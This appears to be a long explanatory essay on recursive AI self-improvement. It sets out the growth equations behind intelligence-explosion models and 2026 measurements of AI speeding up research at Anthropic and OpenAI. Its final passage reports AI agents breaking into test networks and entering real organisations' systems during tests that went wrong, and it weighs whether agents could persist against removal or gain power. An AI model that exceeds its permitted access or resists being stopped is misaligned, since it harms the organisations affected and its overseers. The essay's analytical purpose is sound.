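Bostrom's account of takeoff left open whether progress would speed up or slow down once AI systems did all the work of improving AI. Better systems would get more research done, but each improvement would be harder to find than the last, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger. Economists already had an equation that contains both effects, and most of the recent models of self-improvement start from it.

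### The basic equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to explain technological progress. Applied to AI, it reads:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software. If A doubles, a developer needs half as much computing power for the same result. The left side is how fast A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity.

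The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. Two teams may try the same idea, and large organisations spend more of their time on coordination. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers working at once make progress about 1.5 times as fast.

The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to L^λ/A^β. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate that a fixed number of human researchers can achieve by about a quarter. On Jones's account, technology has kept growing steadily because the number of researchers grew too.

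AI researchers differ from human ones because better software increases their number. If C is the computing power available to run them, then L is proportional to C × A, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many. Putting CA in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

These models hold C fixed to test whether better software alone could drive an explosion. The growth exponent, r, is then 1 + λ − β. If r is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises as A rises, so the acceleration is self-sustaining. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises.

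The exponent is above 1 exactly when λ/β is above 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson state the condition this way in a 2025 report and call the ratio r. Readers comparing papers therefore have to check whether r is the exponent or the ratio. Both are above 1 when progress accelerates, but their values otherwise differ.

The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote Forethought's paper on the dynamics of intelligence explosions, points out that this equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour but not any gain in intelligence. He suggests treating it as something of a lower bound, because the systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

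### Two cases, worked through

The percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes six months.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = β | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth exponent r | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Ratio λ/β | 1.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.87 | 1 | 1.15 |
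| Length of the tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 21 months |
| Time to a thousandfold gain | 35 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| Time to a millionfold gain | 43 months | 10 years | 50 years |

With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the doublings take 6 months, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0 and so on. Their total length never exceeds about 46 months, however many there are, so the equation gives infinite efficiency in just under four years. Infinite efficiency is impossible, so the equation must stop being accurate before then, but it could still describe the first thousandfold gain well.

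If the two values are swapped, progress never stops, but it soon becomes slow by the AI industry's standards. The two scenarios differ only by 0.2 in each exponent, and nobody can measure either exponent that precisely.

### Vertical asymptotes and generation time

The first curve in the table has a vertical asymptote, a date at which A becomes infinite. Ord worked out when this can happen for any rule of the form dA/dt = f(A), where f gives the speed of progress at each level of A. Near a given level, each unit of progress takes a time of 1/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level all the way to infinity gives the integral

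∫ dA/f(A)

If the integral is finite, the curve has a vertical asymptote. For the equation dA/dt = kA^r, the integral is finite whenever r is above 1, so every curve in this family that grows faster than exponentially reaches infinity in a finite time.

If dA/dt is instead proportional to A log A, A grows faster than exponentially but is finite at every date. Each doubling takes less time than the last, with the *n*th taking roughly 6/*n* months (6, 3, 2, 1.5 and so on). These times shrink too slowly for their sum to have a limit.

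An asymptote matters less than it might seem. In this pattern the first ten doublings take under 18 months, about half as long as in the first column of the table. That column reaches infinity at month 46, but by then this pattern has gone through more than 1,200 doublings, far beyond anything physically possible. So although this pattern never reaches infinity, it is faster over any range that could matter in practice.

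Ord would treat such curves as a minor case if self-improvement were continuous, because few rules produce them. But improvements come in rounds, since a new model can't help with research until somebody has trained and tested it. The length of a round is the generation time. If it can never be less than a week, only about 52 rounds fit into a year. Each round adds a finite amount, so there is no asymptote, no matter how large the gains are.

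Ord proves that when progress comes in rounds, capability can reach an asymptote, rising to infinity in a finite period, only if generation times shrink fast enough to fit infinitely many rounds into that period and the gains add up without limit. Very large gains can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. For example, a system that squared its capability every six months would soon far surpass everything else but would never reach infinity. A system that gained a fixed amount in each round would reach infinity if every round took half as long as the last.

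In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, described a thought experiment in which each round of improvement takes half as long as the last. AI systems take over the work of doubling the speed of computers, and they run on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years. The systems are then twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the infinite series is over after four years.

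In practice, generation times probably have a minimum. An agent can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Ord expects the fastest of these improvement loops to run out of improvements quickly without progress in the slower ones, because each loop improves only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

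A floor on the time each round takes would limit the first curve in the table fairly early. The curve's sixth doubling takes three months. If training and testing a model also took three months, every later generation would have to be more than twice as efficient as the last to stay on the curve. Ord finds it plausible that each round would instead bring a roughly constant percentage gain. Growth would then speed up while AI was shortening the rounds, settle into a new, much faster exponential, and level off as improvements ran out.

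Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar limit by a different method, using a reproduction number like the one in epidemiology. This number compares how much a small gain in AI capability boosts later research with how quickly research gets harder. Above 1, gains amplify from one development cycle to the next. Hiring more people or buying more computers makes this happen sooner, but a gain can never multiply by more than the reproduction number in each cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a gain can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year.

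In Burtsev's basic model, extra people and computers speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, so progress can be fast even when no loop is amplifying itself. The loop may also run through several companies. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and improvements passing between them add 0.4 in each direction. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, which somebody who studied only one company could miss.

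### What past progress implies about the ratio

Researchers can estimate λ/β from history without knowing either exponent. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, growing research effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of research. The ratio then equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If a field has to double its effort every time it doubles its efficiency, the ratio is 1.

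*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of the ratio. The central values are 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision in each of two studies, and 1.89 for language models. Only the language-model estimate has a range wholly above 1 (1.07 to 3.21). These historical estimates put the ratio close to the dividing line of 1, where it is hardest to forecast whether self-improvement would speed up or fade.

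Tadepalli also objects to the basic equation because it assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work a unit of computing power does on those tasks.

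A lasting acceleration needs improvements in both efficiency and capability. With efficiency gains alone, the tasks that still require people limit the overall pace. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, and the total supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

The share of tasks that AI can do is hard to observe, so Tadepalli estimates its growth from METR's time horizons and the lengths of METR's test tasks. On these figures, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people. The returns figure for each requirement must be above 1. It is 3.45 for capability. For efficiency it is only 1.07, because the efficiency of AI software has grown about 2.5-fold a year while the number of research staff has grown about 2.4-fold.

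Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges in the literature, and 49 per cent of them produced an explosion. That share depends on how wide the ranges are, so Tadepalli says it is not the probability of an explosion. It also rests on the assumption that computing power for experiments never runs short.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

AI researchers would need computing power to test ideas as well as to run. A laboratory might have a million AI researchers but only enough spare computing power for ten large training experiments a year. Better thinking might help it choose those ten well, or learn the same things from much smaller experiments. Whether a software-only explosion is possible may depend on how far better thinking can make up for the shortage of large experiments.

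Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this through the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power in research. If σ is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce computing power, and the condition for an explosion is still that λ is greater than β.

If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of computers caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress then accelerates only if β is negative, which means that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of λ counts. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, labour would have to account for more than two-thirds of research effort for progress to accelerate.

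They estimated σ from how companies responded as computing power became much cheaper relative to staff. Their 27 observations cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek in various years between 2014 and 2024. The first estimate of σ was 2.58, which suggests that labour and computing power are good substitutes. The second was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

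The two estimates cover the same companies but differ in what they count as the input to research. The first counts raw computing power. Its price fell sharply, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as buyers do when they replace a more expensive product with a cheaper one. The second counts experiments on models close to the size of the company's largest. These experiments became more expensive because the largest models grew faster than computing got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on them, which suggests that they couldn't do without these experiments.

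Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for most companies' research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training. If the true proportion changed over the years, the second estimate could be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent. That would make research computing about nine times training computing rather than a third of it, although the categories may not match exactly.

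The underlying disagreement is about how well small experiments predict results in large models. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, the same computers can run a thousand times as many useful tests. Whitfill and Wu assume that this advantage stays constant. If AI systems doing research became much better than people at learning from small tests, they would ease the bottleneck, even if the second estimate was correct for human researchers.

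Computing power could also limit how useful discoveries are once researchers have made them. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that past algorithmic progress helped large training runs more than small ones. If this continued, a laboratory with fixed computing power might discover excellent methods that it couldn't use. Cunningham and colleagues reasonably reply that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. With a fixed computing budget, they would look for different methods, as many academic laboratories already do.

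### Too many researchers at once

Even with plenty of computers, some work can't be done in parallel. The basic equation keeps λ constant, so with λ at 0.6, a millionfold increase in researchers makes progress about 4,000 times as fast. Nobody has tested an increase anywhere near that large. If only a limited number of useful things could be tried at once, λ would fall towards zero as the number of researchers rose. The growth exponent would then fall towards 1 − β, the value it would have without the extra researchers.

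Burtsev notes that limits on parallel work and coordination may slow an AI-driven acceleration before generation time does. Nathan Lambert makes the same point less formally in Interconnects, arguing that each extra agent adds less. Cunningham and colleagues report a little supporting evidence from a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents' gains roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while returns to spending on human labour held up much better. But more capable agents might find more to do, so the result is stronger evidence about the models tested than about research in general.

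### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate the strength of the whole loop from current data. They break it into three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. The loop sustains an acceleration if their product is above 1:

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on AI capability) > 1

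The return to research is the same quantity as λ/β. It is estimated at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year.

The model uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, to estimate how efficiency affects capability. The elasticity is about 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the next doubling to come as quickly as the last, those 4.5 points must double research effort, which requires an increase of roughly 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so under this model the loop would sustain itself if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

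Nobody has measured the effect of capability on research effort, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly by comparing two Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey the company published in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which would give the self-improvement loop a little under 60 per cent of the strength it needs.

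The 9 per cent figure is probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, and faster engineering does not speed up research by the same factor, because research also needs computing power. But a rising trend may not show up in an average over 16 points. They expect the effect to be growing, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

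The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also list a study in which Anson Ho estimates efficiency gains at tenfold a year when all stages of development are counted. Using that figure instead of a threefold gain raises the return to research to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which is below the 9 per cent estimate. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reports a 100-fold rise in the share of research computing that goes to its coding agents. The available numbers are therefore consistent with either answer, though the ones Cunningham and colleagues chose suggest that the loop is still too weak.

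In a note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They can think of many reasons why an acceleration might fade but don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Why Naam thinks the loop is much weaker

Naam's essay, published 12 days after this paper, cites the paper's model in a chart of the loop's strength. But Naam concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the calibration implies that less than doubling its strength would be enough.

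Most of this gap could come from different estimates of how much AI helps researchers. In the same model, with the other two numbers unchanged, a loop that is 5 to 10 times too weak means a gain of only 1.5 to 3 per cent a point. Over 16 points, AI would have made research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, rather than four. That range is believable, since technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would make the loop about 3.5 to 7 times too weak.

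Naam's doubts about benchmarks also support a low figure, because they imply that a point on Epoch's index adds less to research than the engineers' impressions suggest. His estimate is reasonable for the first half of 2026 but weaker as a forecast, because the number he relies on is the one most likely to rise as agents take over longer pieces of research. Going from 3 per cent a point to 15 would be a fivefold increase, but the effect was close to zero only a few years ago.

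### Narrow explosions and slower loops

Software progress might also accelerate only for a while, or only in some areas. If AI can improve only one part of the training process, progress speeds up until the other parts use most of the resources, as in Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

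They also distinguish the narrow capabilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI systems might become extremely good at programming and mathematics but improve much more slowly at tasks that are hard to score. The software loop could then run at full speed without producing a system that met Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

Other feedback loops might add to a weak software loop. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe two more, in which AI improves chip technology and chip production. They argue that these could still drive an explosion if the software loop faded, and that this explosion would start more gradually but could become very fast. Cunningham and colleagues include a related loop in which better AI earns revenue that pays for more computers. In their model the strengths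 of these loops add up, so on their calibration the economic loops would have to supply only the missing 0.4. They expect such loops to be slower, and the effect of AI capability on economic output has barely been measured.

### The number that would settle most of it

Tadepalli's simulations suggest that the growth rate of software efficiency is the most valuable thing to measure. Knowing it exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, and existing estimates differ by a factor of about ten. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, but in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

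The effect of AI capability on research effort is probably the better thing to measure, as long as computing power stays fixed during the measurement. This effect would show how close the self-improvement loop is to the threshold, while better efficiency data would mainly show where the threshold lies. The measurement would also reflect compute bottlenecks, because a better model can't add much to research that is waiting for experiments to finish.

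An AI company could measure this effect by randomly giving some research teams a new model and others the previous one, with the same staff and computers, and comparing how much each team improves training. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a much cheaper survey to estimate how easily labour and computing power replace each other. Research managers would say how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

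A single result would not be enough, because the effect changes as models improve. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can't reveal whether a curve has an asymptote unless one assumes its shape in advance. If monthly growth went from 10 per cent to 20, then 30, and continued in that pattern, A would still be finite at every date, even though the early figures look like the start of a singularity. Ord therefore also wants companies to report their generation times. If a company repeated the experiment with each new model and published the result and the generation time, outsiders could see whether the effect was approaching the threshold and how quickly each gain fed into the next model.

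## Whether AI is speeding up AI research: the measurements

The most direct evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to its internal records in 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and that AI was responsible for most of the change. OpenAI has since published data that seem to show an even sharper acceleration, though researchers disagree about its cause.

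### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the work from 12 August to 29 October. It held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse the data.

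The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's models improved on this index before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analysed the data in other ways, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. "About twice as fast" is therefore a judgement, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks.

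METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If the 80 per cent refers to the extra 0.9, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so publishing it might not have settled the dispute.

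### Other explanations for the faster pace

A new and larger family of models could produce a single jump in scores that looks like a faster trend. Anthropic introduced such a family, Mythos, in 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a jump at Mythos and no other change in pace. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule out that reading. Adding the latest of them raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

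A mixture of the two is harder to rule out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with different sets of models and trend lines. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted the points quite well. That slope would still be a large acceleration, but part of the 1.9 would have come from a one-off increase in model size.

After METR's assessment came out, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) raised a more serious objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread. The rate of progress of Anthropic's models doubled in late 2025, but this may be a delayed effect of the switch to reasoning models, which developers train with large-scale reinforcement learning, rewarding outputs that score well. Progress at the frontier had already doubled in speed in 2024, when OpenAI introduced such models, while Anthropic's models showed no speed-up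 at that time. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to be a plausible cause of that first doubling. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

This explanation fits METR's view that other factors helped to start the speed-up. METR disagrees about why progress has stayed fast, but its reasons are redacted. If a late switch to reinforcement learning explains the speed-up, Anthropic's scores should keep rising along a straight line, as OpenAI's did after 2024, until the method yields less. If AI assistance is the main cause and keeps getting stronger, the line should eventually bend upwards. One year of scattered data points is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

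### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic had published its own estimate three months earlier, in its August 2026 risk report, which described the speed-up from AI as considerable but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report that METR read. The private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

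The difference matters because a twofold speedup is the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, reads the public findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

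In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may have crossed the early warning threshold by then. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

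METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's evidence in May, in a review of the company's February risk report. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used Claude. The survey's sample was small, its answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, such as METR's own tests of the model.

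An earlier experiment shows why surveys of this kind need checking. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers could use AI on some tasks but not on others. The developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower. The slowdown is out of date, since the trial used models from early 2025, and by February 2026 METR (2026) was describing new data on how AI accelerates developers. But the developers' misjudgement is still a reason for caution about the informal reports Cotra cites, in which Anthropic staff say internal models make them about 12 times as productive.

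### Why eight times as much code is not eight times as much research

Anthropic also publishes figures on code, which is easier to count than research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's products and internal systems. In the second quarter of 2026, the average contributor at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024.

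Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used a standard economic model to estimate what this increase is worth. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, such as reading, planning experiments and discussing results. In the simplest version of the model, research output is

R = C^½ × N^½

where C is the amount of code and N is the amount of other work. If C rises eightfold and N stays the same, R rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

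The overall gain stays near 2.8 even if code is a better or worse substitute for other work than the equation assumes, as long as researchers divide their time sensibly. If extra code were nearly useless without more planning, researchers would spend less time coding, so producing eight times as much code would have required an enormous increase in coding speed, which would free a lot of time for planning. If code could replace most other work, they would spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller increase in speed would be enough to produce eight times as much.

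The larger doubt is whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines with AI as without it for comparable tasks. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.8 reduces the eightfold increase to about 4.4 times, and the gain in research output to 2.1 times. People also write programs they wouldn't have bothered with when each one took an afternoon. If Claude's code is 1.5 times as long as necessary and half of what would remain after trimming has little value, the gain in research output falls to 1.6 times.

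Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggests that if computing power stays the same, the pace of research rises roughly with the 0.55 power of researchers' speed. By this rule, research goes about 1.8 times as fast if researchers are 2.8 times as productive, but only 1.3 times as fast if they are 1.6 times as productive. So eight times as much code is consistent with METR's estimate of AI's contribution, but also with a considerably smaller contribution.

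Cotra works in the opposite direction, inferring from the doubling in progress how much help researchers must be getting. Progress comes from better algorithms and from the additional computing power Anthropic trains on each year, so for overall progress to double without faster growth in computing power, algorithms must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use them up faster, so Cotra settles on about 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty.

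That is far above Kwa's 2.8. Part of the gap may be real, since Kwa's data end in June, before Anthropic had its latest models, and his figure counts only help with code. But on Cotra's assumptions, a labour gain of 2.8 would make overall progress only about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. Unless researchers' productivity rose steeply over the summer, either some other cause contributed more than METR thinks or Cotra's model overestimates the labour needed for a given speed-up.

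Measurements of code and speed also provide little evidence of who directs the research. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data on automation that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to doing all of it by the end of that year. Todd's dates depend on the trend continuing, and they imply that people still led most of the work in November 2026.

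### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026 OpenAI released a different kind of measurement, its record of pretraining loss. A base model, which has not yet gone through reinforcement learning, gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that came next and the logarithm is natural. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69.

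OpenAI tested 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the probability a model typically gives to the right continuation used to rise by about 2 per cent a year and now rises by about 17 per cent a year. The usual scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, would suggest a slowdown.

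METR's estimate of the multiple ranges from 4 to 10 depending on how METR fits the trend, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish technology site Techkoll.

The acceleration may also have a mundane cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. The model that ended this stretch, Spud, dates from around March 2026, almost exactly when the curve bends. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then quickly scaled up a few times on computers it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but considers it the explanation that any other must improve on.

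A rough calculation shows that the backlog could be large enough to explain the faster progress. Half a year at the new rate lowers the loss by about 0.08. If OpenAI made nearly all its earlier progress in the half of the period when it wasn't stuck, its normal rate was about 0.044 a year, and two missed years would leave a backlog of about 0.09. At the old average rate, which includes the years when OpenAI was stuck, the backlog would be only about 0.04.

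*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, includes Anthropic's own loss curve. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was replying to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories use loss to set limits on their pace. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. It adds that part of the contrast may arise because OpenAI's curve was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. That supports gw's account of OpenAI, but a backlog there wouldn't explain a speed-up at Anthropic. The companies also used different test data, so nobody can directly compare the sizes of their speed-ups.

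Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. Techkoll reports that, according to Kaplan, large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capabilities, including scores on Epoch's index, but hardly changed the loss.

The reverse seems to have happened at OpenAI in 2026, when its loss fell sharply but neither Epoch's index nor METR's own capability index showed a break in trend. In a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers offer a hypothesis to explain this. Loss measures how well a model predicts one piece of text at a time, whereas the capability indices test models that can write as much as they like before answering, and models differ in how well they use that extra text. A company could therefore improve its base models quickly while making less progress on using long outputs, or the other way round, and the indices would stay close to their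 trends. If the hypothesis is right, the sevenfold figure describes one ingredient of capability, not the speed of AI progress as a whole.

### Longer tasks and weaker judgement

METR's time horizons measure what finished systems can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, these models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

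The doubling time is more reliable than the number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for error in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could also change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

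Models' results are less impressive on the parts of research that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Salvaggio's point about research questions also applies to evaluations, because no program can check whether one was worth designing.

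### Faster progress, but not yet a self-sustaining process

A laboratory can use AI to double its pace without starting a self-reinforcing process. Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout the period METR studied, so the data don't show what would have happened had it stayed fixed. The scores since October 2025 also fit a steeper straight line, whereas a self-reinforcing process should produce a curve that keeps getting steeper. Cotra rightly notes, however, that AI's help would have to keep increasing just to hold the new pace as ideas got harder to find.

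In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers what the findings imply for each link in the feedback loop. His largest update is that a more capable model seems to provide much more research labour than he expected. He also now thinks that extra research effort produces somewhat more progress than he had believed. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up has even more reason to accept this second update, unless hiring or computing for experiments also accelerated, because something must have made progress faster.

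Davidson changed his mind much less about bottlenecks. Progress roughly doubled while training compute grew no faster than before. This counts against the extreme view that extra labour is almost useless without extra computers, but it doesn't test the moderate view that a shortage of computers would cap progress at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several of them. Davidson concludes that an explosion has become more likely but that "it could still go either way".

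Even Cotra's high estimate doesn't clearly put the feedback loop above the threshold in the model by Cunningham and colleagues, which is roughly 15 per cent per index point. A tenfold gain in labour, spread over the roughly 29 index points a year on METR's trend line, is about 8 per cent per point. This comparison assumes that a point on Anthropic's index is worth about as much as one on Epoch's, and it generously counts the whole gain in labour as a gain in research. But AI models are improving so quickly that a calculation for October 2026 could be out of date within months.

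### Which unpublished figures would settle it

Even without a randomised experiment, Anthropic could publish each major internal model's capability score and the computing power used to train it and to run the experiments behind it. Outsiders could then separate the effect of better research from that of more computing power, and see whether each model's gain was bigger than the last. METR has seen data on most of these quantities, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

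Smaller disclosures would settle some of the side disputes. If OpenAI released the amount of computing power used to train each of its 13 models, researchers could check gw's explanation by measuring how much of the fall in loss came from larger training runs. If Anthropic reported how its researchers divide their time and how much of Claude's code they later delete, Kwa's estimate would require fewer guesses.

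Anthropic reasonably worries that a list of what sped up its research would show competitors how to do the same, but it could show the figures to a government without publishing them. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the full assessment. Lawmakers would then at least know why METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, and which bottlenecks it looked for and did not find.

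## How far AI systems can act across computer networks

AI agents can now break into a well-built test network without human help, and in 2026 agents from several companies entered real organisations' systems during tests that went wrong. None of these agents is reported to have kept its access for long against people trying to remove it, or to have kept running after its operators stopped it. There is good evidence for the weak claim about high-bandwidth influence, that digital systems have many fast channels, but much less for the strong claim that they could gain and hold power.

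### Speed, copies and shared memory

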